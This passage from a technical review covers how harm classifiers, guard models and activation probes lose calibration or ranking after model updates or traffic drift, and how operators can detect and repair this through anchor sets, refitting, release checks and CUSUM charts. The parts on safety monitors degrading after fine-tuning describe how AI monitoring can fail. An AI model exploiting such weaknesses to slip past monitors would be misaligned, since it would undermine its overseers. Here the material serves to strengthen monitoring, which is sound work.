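Individual pass/fail decisions remained poor after correction. With a pass mark of 600 and no correction, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. Correcting its average score lowered the wrongly failed share to 10% but raised the wrongly passed share to 16%, so more than a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones. The human scores were also imperfect, as they came from websites where students submit practice essays.

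Both grading studies are indirect evidence about harm classifiers. A grade for a proposal or an essay isn't a probability, so nobody can check it against the share of cases that turn out positive. The judges also wrote their scores as text, in whole points or fixed steps, whereas many guard models return a continuous probability computed from logits. Ties like Mistral's should be less common with continuous scores, although the reasoning guard that Na tested gave almost all its scores at 0 or 1.

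Each study also has only five pairs. For the hosted models, a shift could come from the provider's software as well as the model's weights. The ten pairs show that updates do not always move scores in the same direction, but they are too few to estimate how often a typical update causes trouble.

### Classifiers that read another model's representation

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested a classifier more like those in safety systems. It detects toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally. If the operator updates the language model but not the classifier, the classifier receives embeddings unlike the ones it learned from.

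Sahoo and colleagues trained the classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They then kept the classifier fixed and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test comments' embeddings. Calibration error rose from 6.1% to 26.9% according to a figure in the paper, or from 1.2% to 22.6% according to the text, an increase of about 21 percentage points in both cases.

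AUROC also fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, so the classifier ranked examples no better than chance. This failure is much worse than the doubled logits, because no calibration map can restore a lost ranking. Average confidence was a poor warning sign, as it fell only from 85% to 73% while accuracy dropped to about 52%.

Sahoo and colleagues did not update a language model in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a real update would have a similar effect. They list the size of the drift in production updates as unknown. The noise was also much larger than they suggest. They describe a noise level of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, while the whole embedding has a length of 1. The total noise then has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, enough to turn the embedding by about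 31 degrees.

They report that ranking also fell to near chance when they added the same small vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because according to their formula the change should move all the scores by almost the same amount and leave the order nearly intact. The program may have done something different from the formula, so the exact figures deserve caution.

Real updates have damaged ranking much less. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, personal information and two other safety-related properties. Duan then changed the language models in up to 12 ways without retraining the probes, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

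Quantization had little effect. AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 comparisons, and it never fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning, which trains the language model further on new examples, caused drops of 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, and took AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%. For the probes that detect harmful requests, AUROC dropped by 0.05 or more in 36% of comparisons across all the updates.

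Duan also trained new probes on the updated models for 42 of the comparisons. These probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the embeddings still contained the information, but in a different direction. Random noise destroys information, so a new probe can't recover it. Retraining the classifier is therefore a realistic repair after fine-tuning, even when rescaling its old scores is not enough.

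It remains uncertain how often fine-tuning damages the ranking. The median drop in AUROC was 0.037 in Duan's experiments with one common method, but about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models. Shire and Kim used a different language model and different data, and they couldn't determine which difference was responsible. Neither study fitted a temperature or a Platt curve to a probe before the update and then measured how well calibrated its probabilities were afterwards. For harm classifiers, the evidence that an old calibration map fails therefore comes from changes in scores and error rates, and the resulting calibration error is still largely unmeasured.

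## Records over time: when refitting helps and when it harms

The experiments that replaced a model kept the test cases the same, so any change in the scores had to come from the model. In a live log, the cases can change too. Suppose the messaging service's probabilities were right in March, but in April only 5% of the messages given a probability of 10% turn out to be harmful. A model update that added 0.75 to every logit would have this effect, and so would a fall in the base rate from 0.5% to 0.24% with no update.

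### Did the model change, or did the messages?

The operator can score a few hundred old messages again in April and compare the results with the saved March scores. Any difference beyond ordinary variation between runs comes from the model or the software around it. The operator can then use recent labelled messages to check whether the probabilities fit current traffic.

| Old messages, scored again | Fresh labelled messages | Likely cause |
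|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Probabilities wrong | The traffic or the labelling changed |
| Logits 0.75 higher | Logits 0.75 too high | The model changed |
| Logits 0.75 higher | Wrong by some other amount | Both changed |
| Logits 0.75 higher | Probabilities right | Two changes cancelled out |

An operator who checked only fresh messages would miss the last case, and would be surprised when the base rate returned to normal.

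The right repair depends on what changed. If harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the base-rate correction is enough. If a popular new game fills the service with mock threats, harm becomes rarer only at the scores those messages get, and the base-rate correction would make the probabilities at other scores wrong. The labels can also change while the messages stay the same, for example if the service starts counting insults as harmful. To detect this, reviewers can relabel some old messages under the current rules without seeing the old labels.

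### Frozen models in a changing population

Medicine has long records of how models perform when nobody updates them. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well as before but overpredicted the risk, and in the regression models the overprediction grew over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that AUROC stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with acute kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

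Sometimes a falling base rate explains only part of the miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The patients were getting older, so the model assigned them higher risks. AUROC showed no lasting decline.

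Newer studies have found similar drift. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on a 2016 US health survey to predict who had lost six or more teeth. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had gone from 101% to 79% of the number predicted, and ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) predicted which emergency patients at a children's hospital in Perth would be admitted, then added up the probabilities to forecast the beds needed each day. Without updates, the model's ranking of patients also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average error in the daily forecast rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, a large error for a department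 that admits about 38 children a day.

The closest of these studies to the messaging service concerns a fairly rare harm. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, used 14 survey answers to estimate whether US high-school students had attempted suicide in the past year. They applied the 2015 score unchanged to four later surveys. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the number of reported attempts ranged from 82.5% to 102.1% of the predicted number. The slopes were all close to 1, so the error was almost entirely a shift in level. In 2017, when the error was largest, a predicted probability of 10% corresponded to an actual probability of about 8%.

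Ma and colleagues also split the change between surveys into two parts. From 2015 to 2017, students' answers shifted towards higher risk, which by itself would have raised the attempt rate by 0.4 percentage points. But students who gave the same answers were less likely to report an attempt in 2017 than in 2015, which lowered the rate by 1.6 points.

Calibration doesn't always drift, though. The 2021 survey needed no correction, and Ma and colleagues cite a study in which a suicide-risk model stayed calibrated over about 13 million later health visits.

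### Refitting on the last few hours

When probabilities have drifted, the obvious repair is to refit the calibration map on the newest labels. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), maps fitted on a later period's own outcomes cut the ECE for that period by 64% to 93%, which gives an idea of the most that refitting could achieve. A lender needs the probabilities before it knows the outcomes, so in practice it has to fit the map on one period and use it in the next.

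Rui Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, measured how well refitting on recent data works for predicting clicks on advertisements. The data cover 40.4 million ads shown over ten days in October 2014, of which people clicked 17%. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days, then moved the training period forward by one day and repeated the experiment. Before each test period, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the preceding six hours. Three models, four test days, two training periods and two methods gave 48 refits.

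Refitting raised the ECE in 16 of the 48 cases. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 14 and 17. The best refit cut the ECE by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038, while the worst raised it by 107%, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

Six hours can differ from the day that follows, which is a likelier reason than a shortage of data, since every six-hour slice contained at least 620,000 ads and Platt scaling fits only two numbers. In the worst case, the logistic regression's predictions were on average 0.71 percentage points too low during the evening used for fitting, so the new map raised them. The next day, the uncorrected predictions were 0.31 points too high. Raising them by 0.71 points would make them about 1.0 point too high, close to the measured ECE of 1.1 points.

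Liu then varied the length of the fitting slice. The counts below leave out the first test day after each training period because the longer slices would have used part of that day for fitting.

| Hours of data used for the refit | Refits that raised the ECE, out of 36 (range over three runs) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 9–11 |

The 12-hour slice worked best, and it kept 88% of its advantage when Liu thinned it to the size of the one-hour slice, about 93,000 ads. The range of hours covered therefore seems to matter more than the number of ads. But a full day did worse than half a day, and Liu could not establish why. Afternoon hours were the most useful, but the afternoon slices also differed from the others in age and size. The data cover only ten days from one source, so the 12-hour result may not hold elsewhere.

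Liu also tried refitting only when the ECE on the fitting slice was above a limit. A limit chosen for the first training period did not help in the second, because a slice's ECE was only weakly correlated (0.39) with the next day's ECE.

Both versions of the logistic regression scored every ad from 28 and 29 October, so these overlapping test days also isolate the effect of changing the model. The version trained on data one day newer had an ECE 20% higher on the first day and 27% higher on the second, so more recent training data did not improve its calibration. For the neural networks, random variation between training runs was too large to tell whether newer data helped.

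A random split of the ten days into training and test data would have understated the error, because it gave the logistic regression an ECE only 55% to 62% as high as the one measured on the first day after training. An operator should therefore test a calibration map on cases newer than the ones used to fit it.

In Liu's simulated auction, refitting changed profit by only −0.21% to +0.26%, partly because the original errors were only about one percentage point. Refitting can help more when the errors are large. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 24 models of antibiotic resistance from one hospital on data from later periods, and isotonic regression reduced the median ECE from 0.32 to 0.014. That figure is also optimistic because of how they chose between calibration maps.

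### Recalibrate, retrain or wait

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared update policies on 1.35 million loans, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through nine yearly windows, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that a recalibration costs 1 unit and a retraining costs 5.

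| Policy | Average AUROC | Average ECE | Average yearly change in AUROC plus ECE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration achieved almost the same average ECE as yearly retraining at a fifth of the cost. It couldn't improve the ranking, which was already poor. It also made performance less steady from year to year, perhaps because each isotonic map overfit the previous year's loans.

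The triggered policy recalibrates the model after a moderate change in the loan data if the ECE is poor. After a large change, it retrains the model, then recalibrates it if the ECE or AUROC is poor. The study doesn't include a policy of retraining and recalibrating every year, so it doesn't show whether that would be worth the extra work.

Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy because it had the steadiest results and cost 73% less than yearly retraining. The evidence for its steadiness is weak, because they chose the triggers using the same nine years on which they report the results, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Their measure of steadiness also counts improvements as instability. When they counted only years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining did slightly better. The policy's reported cost is also unclear. It totals 12 units, but one retraining and two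 recalibrations should cost only 7. The other 5 may be for initial training, which was not counted for the "never update" policy.

A slightly different trigger setting led to one recalibration instead of two and had a lower average ECE, at 0.026. As in Liu's experiment, an extra refit can make calibration worse.

The Perth study is better evidence on how often to retrain. Over five years, the average error in the bed forecast was 2.6 with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with no retraining. But Williams and colleagues didn't test recalibration alone, which might have removed much of the error with less effort.

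How much to refit also depends on the number of labels. Ma and colleagues compared three updates of their suicide-attempt score: changing only the offset b, changing the slope and offset, and refitting the whole model. With 250 new labels, of which only about 19 to 27 were attempts, refitting the whole model lowered AUROC by about 0.04. Changing only the offset gave a better Brier score in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

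With 1,000 labels, adjusting the offset alone brought the score within tolerance in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 66% to 84% when slope and offset were adjusted together. With 2,000 labels, adjusting the offset alone succeeded in 92% to 100%. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also found offset-only recalibration simple and consistent. However, this method corrects only shifts in the overall level of the score. When the score was already accurate, as in 2021, updating it on a small sample mainly added random error.

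Ma and colleagues' 1,000 labels contained roughly 100 attempts. The messaging service would need about 20,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 harmful ones.

### Late labels and missing labels

None of these studies followed a harm classifier, and the biggest difference is how late the labels can arrive. An advertiser knows within hours whether someone clicked, but a service may learn only weeks later that a message was a real threat. If half of last week's harmful messages haven't been discovered yet, a calibration map fitted on that week will give probabilities about half as high as the true ones.

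Harmful messages are also much rarer than clicks. The messaging service carries about 250 in 12 hours, whereas even Liu's thinned 12-hour slice contained about 16,000 clicks. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of a hospital's own admissions. The lesson from Liu's experiment that labels should cover the range of conditions in which the map will be used probably does carry over. For the messaging service, that means spreading them over different hours and days instead of taking the latest ones.

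Many cases never get a label. If reviewers read only the messages that the classifier flags, the service has selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses this term for data in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields affected by selective labels.

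Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 messages a day, of which 400 are harmful, and misses another 100 harmful ones. Then people start making threats in a new slang that the classifier scores below 0.5%. This adds 500 harmful messages a day, raising the number it misses from 100 to 600. The review queue still contains 1,000 messages, 400 of them harmful, so a reliability diagram drawn from it doesn't change.

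Labels can mislead even at scores where the service has plenty of them. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model, which appeared to overpredict when harmless cases were more likely to be labeled than harmful ones, and to underpredict when the reverse was true. User reports would probably make a model appear to underpredict, since people mostly report messages that are harmful. Blocking has the opposite effect if the service relies on reports for its labels, because users can't report messages they never received.

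In the simulation, weighting the labelled cases recovered the true curve. But the weights depend on how likely each case was to get a label, which an operator often can't work out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that it isn't feasible to adjust for unrecorded factors that influenced the selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even without hidden factors.

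If the operator also labels a random sample of the unflagged messages, every message has a known chance of getting a label. The sample can be denser near the review threshold, as long as the operator records the sampling rates. Suppose that each day 2,000 unflagged messages score between 0.5% and 2%, and 97,000 score lower. Reviewers could read one in 10 of the first group and one in 200 of the second, or about 685 messages a day. When the operator fits or checks the map, each label gets a weight of 10 in the first group and 200 in the second.

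If 80 of the 100 missed harms are in the lower group, reviewers will find about three of them a week. After the new slang appears, they will find about 20. At the costs used earlier, the extra reviews cost 1,370 a day, while missing 500 more harmful messages costs 50,000. The sample is large enough to reveal a change of this size within a week. Recalibrating the lowest scores would require combining several months of labels, because three harmful messages are far too few.

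## Checking calibration at each release

As noted earlier, OpenAI warns customers that its moderation model will keep changing and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. But *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for the current version, describes the scores as calibrated and predicts that they will be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models".

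Customers have little evidence for judging that prediction. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a ranking measure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no calibration figures. The scores are also based on OpenAI's definitions of harm, so a service with different rules would need its own calibration map even if the model never changed.

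An image sent without text gets a score of 0 for harassment and the other categories that cover only text. These zeros aren't estimates, because the model doesn't assess images for those categories, so an operator should leave them out of any calibration fit. The service can also return an error instead of scores, and a program that treats a missing score as 0 would let the message through.

### Pinned versions and moving names

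Providers often offer a model under both a dated name, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, and an alias. The dated name always refers to the same version, while the alias refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. OpenAI's model page *omni-moderation* lists the alias "omni-moderation-latest" and a single snapshot, from September 2024. That snapshot was still OpenAI's moderation model in June 2026, so the promise of consistent scores across versions had apparently gone untested for 20 months.

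Other aliases change much more often. OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" at a new model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Results can also change under a name without "latest" in it, as GPT-6 Luna's did after the September repair to image encoding. Even fixed versions are eventually retired. On 26 August OpenAI announced that it would shut down four of its transcription models six months later. Pinning a version gives a customer time to check the next one before switching, but the customer will still have to switch eventually.

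### A release check

The following order puts cheap checks first:

1. Record the exact version with every score.
2. Score an anchor set, a fixed set of labelled cases, with both versions.
3. Look for collapsed scores, then a changed order, then a shifted or rescaled range.
4. Refit the calibration map on development data scored by the new version.
5. Test the new map on separate data near each threshold.
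6. Count the cases that change route.
7. Release the new version, hold it or roll back.

Studies support several of these steps separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a harm classifier.

Recording the model version is only sensible practice, though Rafe and Das did it in their audit of Jev. The log should also include the logit, the prompt and the calibration map's version, because a change to any of them can change how a message is handled.

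The anchor set has better support. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals and about 200 calls to the judges, and their stress tests suggest that 24 well-chosen cases are about the minimum. But a hand-built set can exaggerate a change. Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the larger pool. An anchor set is therefore good for identifying the kind of change, and ordinary traffic is better for measuring its size.

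Zhang and Yang also propose limits for the third step.

| Check | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed scores | More than half the cases share one score, or sound and flawed cases are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't deploy |
| Changed order | The two versions agree less about the order than two runs of either version do | Rescore the cases, or keep the old version |
| Shifted scores | The versions disagree about more than 10% of pass/fail decisions | Recalibrate |

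The order matters because recalibrating collapsed or reordered scores can correct their average and hide the fault. The limits are conventions, which Zhang and Yang wrote down after seeing most of their data. They then applied the limits unchanged to the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs, and in both cases the result was to recalibrate. The OpenAI versions disagreed about six of the 48 anchors. If they had disagreed about only four, the check would have found nothing to correct, even though the versions disagreed about a third of the larger pool. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger sample whenever a result is close to a limit.

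The second limit may be too strict. On the pool, all three pairs of open-weight models failed it, including Qwen, whose update Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a shift. A classifier that always gives the same message the same score ranks messages identically on every run, so any reordering by the new version would count as a failure. For a harm classifier, it makes more sense to check on labelled anchors whether the new order is better or worse. If it is better, the operator can release the new version with a new map fitted to labels.

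When harm is rare, most live messages should score close to zero, so more than half of them may share one score even if the classifier works well. The first limit therefore makes sense only on an anchor set with cases from the whole range.

### Finding a shift without new labels

Shire and Kim's method for the third check uses stored harmless prompts. An operator scores the prompts with both versions of the classifier, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each version, and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the old threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update raises the mean by half an old standard deviation and widens the spread by 20%, the same threshold is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 new standard deviations above the new mean, and it flags about 6%.

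Shire and Kim raised an alarm when this estimate changed by at least a factor of two in either direction, and compared the alarms with what happened to other harmless prompts. They did this for 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

| Check | Damaging updates it caught | Harmless updates it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
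| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The simple count did about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. The general test raised false alarms for nearly half of the harmless updates because scores can change a lot without moving many prompts across the threshold. These results all concern false positives, so a stored set of harmful prompts is needed to check whether the new version also catches fewer of them.

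### Refitting and testing

The case for refitting after every model change is strong. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another's threshold.

Shire and Kim tested the simplest refit, which moves the threshold until the classifier again flags 1% of 1,000 stored harmless prompts. On other prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases. Detection didn't always recover. After the update that had raised false positives to 15%, the classifier caught 35% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update. An operator who checks only the false-positive rate would miss this drop.

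These experiments moved thresholds and did not fit probabilities. Refitting a calibration map can also do harm, as it did in about a third of Liu's tests on advertising clicks, so the operator should compare the new map with the old one on data that neither has seen. The operator should make this comparison within the narrow bands around the thresholds described earlier. The choice of bands comes from the decision theory and the sample sizes come from ordinary statistics, but no experiment shows that services that test this way make fewer mistakes.

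### Counting the cases that change route

A tiny change in a calibration map can change the decision for most cases. In one experiment in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a system accepted a model's answer if its score was at least 0.90 and otherwise sent it to a reviewer. Under the original map, the highest score was 0.900015 and the system accepted 73% of answers. A refit lowered the highest score to 0.899516, so the system accepted none and the reviewers' workload nearly quadrupled. If the scores were right, the expected loss hardly changed, because accepting and reviewing have almost the same expected loss at the threshold.

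The opposite can also happen while the totals stay the same. Suppose the messaging service runs the new version alongside the old one for a day without acting on the new scores.

| Old route | New: allow | New: review | New: block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 98,300 | 190 | 10 |
| Review | 200 | 880 | 20 |
| Block | 0 | 30 | 370 |

Both versions allow 98,500 messages, review 1,100 and block 400, so a dashboard of daily totals would show no difference, even though the versions route 450 messages differently. The service only has to label those 450 to find out which version has the lower loss, because the loss is the same wherever the versions agree. With the loss values used earlier, no longer reviewing 200 messages reduces the total loss by 400, while each harmful message among them adds 100. That change therefore lowers the total loss only if fewer than four of the 200 are harmful.

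The operator should make the same count for each group of users, because an overall average can hide a decline in one group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes an update to a model that predicts hospital admissions. With alerts for the top 20% of visits, the update raised the share of admitted patients the model caught from 37.8% to 40.6%. Among patients without laboratory results, however, the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Giving those patients their own threshold brought their share back to 22.4% and kept most of the overall gain, with 40.1% caught across all patients.

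The last step is a judgment, and no study establishes where the limits should be. A reasonable policy is to hold a version if it fails the first check, or if the observed frequency in a threshold band would change which action is right. Rolling back works only if the operator has kept the old model, its calibration map and its thresholds together, because using the old map with the new model is the fault the check is meant to prevent.

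### A score that stands for a false-positive rate

Berlin's method, which he developed at Cisco, avoids much of this work by not producing probabilities. Each release gets a new map from raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.5 always flags 1 in 1,000 harmless cases. A threshold of 0.3 flags 1 in 100, and one of 0.7 flags 1 in 10,000. Between these points the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so a threshold of 0.4 flags about 0.3% of harmless cases. Teams can therefore keep their thresholds from one release to the next.

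To fit the map, the operator scores a large sample of harmless cases with the new model and ranks them by score. In a sample of 64,000, about 0.1% score at least as high as the 64th-highest case, so the map converts that case's raw score to 0.5. The map interpolates linearly between neighbouring points. Berlin also corrects each rate slightly, because slightly fewer harmless cases tend to reach a score chosen by rank than the rank suggests. With 50,000 cases and a target rate of 0.1%, the correction is 0.6% of the rate, while chance alone can move the rate by 28%.

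The size of the sample is the main constraint. If a threshold flags a share p of harmless cases, the 95% margin around an estimate from n cases is about 2·√(p/n) when p is small. Setting this equal to r·p, where r is the relative error the operator will tolerate, gives

n = 4/(r²·p).

Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 25% of its value requires 4/(0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000 harmless cases. Estimating it to within 10% requires 400,000. The number of these cases that must score above the threshold is the sample size times p, which equals 4/r², or 64 for a margin of 25%, however rare false positives are.

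Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. He trained a logistic regression on 30% of the payments, fitted the map on 59,706 legitimate ones and measured the rates on another 139,315 legitimate ones. The last column shows the result of the sample rule for a fitting set of 59,706 payments.

| Fixed score | Raw score | Target rate | Measured rate | Relative margin from the rule |
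|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.05% | 3% |
| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.02% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 26% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 82% |

All four rates are close to their targets, and the two lowest are closer than expected from samples of this size. The last rate is based on 13 payments. Berlin also writes that 24 legitimate payments in the fitting set shared the highest score, which would make any rate between 0 and 0.04% impossible. This contradicts the result at 0.01%, so the two figures may come from different runs.

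The test used one model and one randomly split dataset, so it shows only that the map works on data like the data used to fit it. The method is meant to keep the meaning of scores the same across releases, but it wasn't tested on a real series of them. There is good reason to expect it to work, because each release gets its own fit, but only as long as harmless traffic stays the same. Berlin acknowledges that a change in legitimate users' behavior would shift the rate at every threshold.

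Traffic that contains only harmless messages is also hard to obtain. Suppose the messaging service set its threshold to flag 0.1% of a day's unlabelled traffic. If the 100 highest-scoring messages were all harmful, the threshold would flag those 100, let the other 400 harmful messages through and almost never flag a harmless one. Shire and Kim saw a similar effect with a repair that relied on unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% during the update, detection on one dataset fell from about 40% to between 21% and 23%.

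The service doesn't have to label the whole sample. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless messages depends only on the highest-scoring ones, so in a sample with 64,000 harmless messages, reviewers can read from the highest score down until they have found 64 harmless messages. The sample would also contain about 320 harmful messages, so they would read fewer than 400 in total.

The operator loses the probability that a message is harmful, which thresholds calculated from costs require. The two scales are related through the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful messages caught against the share of harmless ones flagged. The odds of harm at a given score equal the odds across all traffic multiplied by the slope of the curve at that point. In the service's traffic, where the odds are 1 to 199, a probability of 2% corresponds to a slope of about 4. At that point, flagging another 0.1%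 of harmless messages catches another 0.4% of harmful ones, or about 2 harmful messages for every 100 harmless ones flagged.

Finding that point requires labelled harmful messages, and that point shifts when the model gets better at ranking or the base rate changes. On a day with only 50 harmful messages, the slope has to be about 41. Berlin's scale suits an operator who has promised to block no more than 100 harmless messages a day, but one who has to weigh reviews against missed threats still needs probabilities.

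### Thresholds with a guarantee

Berlin's map aims at the target rate, but the true rate can fall above or below it. With 1,000 harmless cases and a target of 1%, the natural choice of threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate then exceeds 1% in about 46% of samples. Berlin describes a stricter rule by Tong and colleagues, which limits the probability that the true rate exceeds the target. With that limit set at 5%, the rule gives the fifth-highest score in this example. The average rate is then about 0.5%, so the threshold catches less harm than the target would allow. With 64,000 cases and a target of 0.1%, the rule gives the 51st-highest score instead of the 64th, and the average rate is 0.08%.

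Learn Then Test, another method that Berlin cites, applies the same idea to other kinds of error, such as the share of harmful messages missed or the average loss per message. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error is too high, and it keeps only the thresholds for which the labelled data reject that hypothesis. Limiting the share of harmful messages missed requires harmful examples in the labelled data.

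Both guarantees assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the threshold will be applied to, scored by the same model. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not meet this assumption. A guarantee calculated on the old scores would not have held for the probe whose false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. Scoring the same harmless cases again with the new model can restore the guarantee if those cases still represent current traffic. Otherwise, the operator needs a new sample.

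A guarantee for each release also gives weaker assurance over a full year. If there are 12 monthly releases, each with a separate sample and exactly a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one threshold exceeds its target is 46%.

### Monitoring between releases

Release checks and guarantees don't help when a model changes without notice. The calibration CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which Franck and colleagues proposed in October 2025, monitors for a loss of calibration as labels arrive. It needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so it also works with models whose internals the customer can't see.

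The operator first chooses an error worth detecting, such as true odds of harm twice as high as the stated ones. For each labelled message, the chart compares how likely the label is under that error with how likely it is if the stated probability is right:

W = ln(likelihood with the error ÷ likelihood without it).

It adds these values up but never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

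If the true odds of harm were double the stated odds, 18.2% of messages with a stated probability of 10% would be harmful. A harmful message therefore adds ln(18.2/10) = 0.60 to the total, and a harmless one subtracts 0.10. The total keeps falling back to zero if 10% of these messages are harmful, but rises by an average of about 0.03 per message if 18% are. Because the total can't go below zero, a long period of good calibration doesn't delay a later alarm.

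The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit. The operator sets this limit by simulating thousands of sets of labels, assuming the classifier's probabilities are correct, and choosing a value that only a given share of the simulated totals exceed. A share of 0.5% should give about one false alarm every 200 time points.

In simulations with calibrated probabilities, the chart gave a false alarm after 205 to 234 time points on average. With one labelled case per time point, it signalled after 37 or 38 time points when the true odds were double or half the stated odds. It took 28 when the logits were twice as extreme as they should be. Detection was easy in these simulations because the stated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. By the same formula, a message with a stated probability of 0.5% provides only about a twentieth as much evidence of doubled odds as the average simulated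 case.

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on their classifier of vehicles and animals, which they had trained and calibrated without any pictures of birds or planes. The chart did not signal during the first 3,500 pictures, which showed only the familiar kinds. From then on, half of the pictures showed birds or planes, and the chart signalled at the 33rd picture after the change. They ran four charts in all, each designed to detect a different error, and two never signalled. An operator who doesn't know which error to expect should run all four and accept more false alarms.

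That experiment made a sudden, large change to the images and kept the model fixed. Franck and colleagues expect slower detection when new kinds of cases appear only occasionally. The chart has not been tested on a model update, although an update that shifts or stretches the logits would cause the kind of error the chart is designed to detect.

Problems with the messaging service's check are most likely to come from its labels. Choosing messages for labelling by their scores doesn't bias the chart, because the chart compares each label with that message's own predicted probability. But if the labels came only from the review queue, the chart would miss messages with new slang that score below the review threshold, so it also needs the random sample of allowed messages. Late labels would also cause false alarms, so the chart should include only messages old enough for their labels to have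 settled.

After a signal that the probabilities no longer match the outcomes, Franck and colleagues advise finding out why before refitting the calibration map. One of the first questions they list is whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it. A version log may answer that immediately. If it doesn't, scoring the anchor set again will show whether the model has changed.
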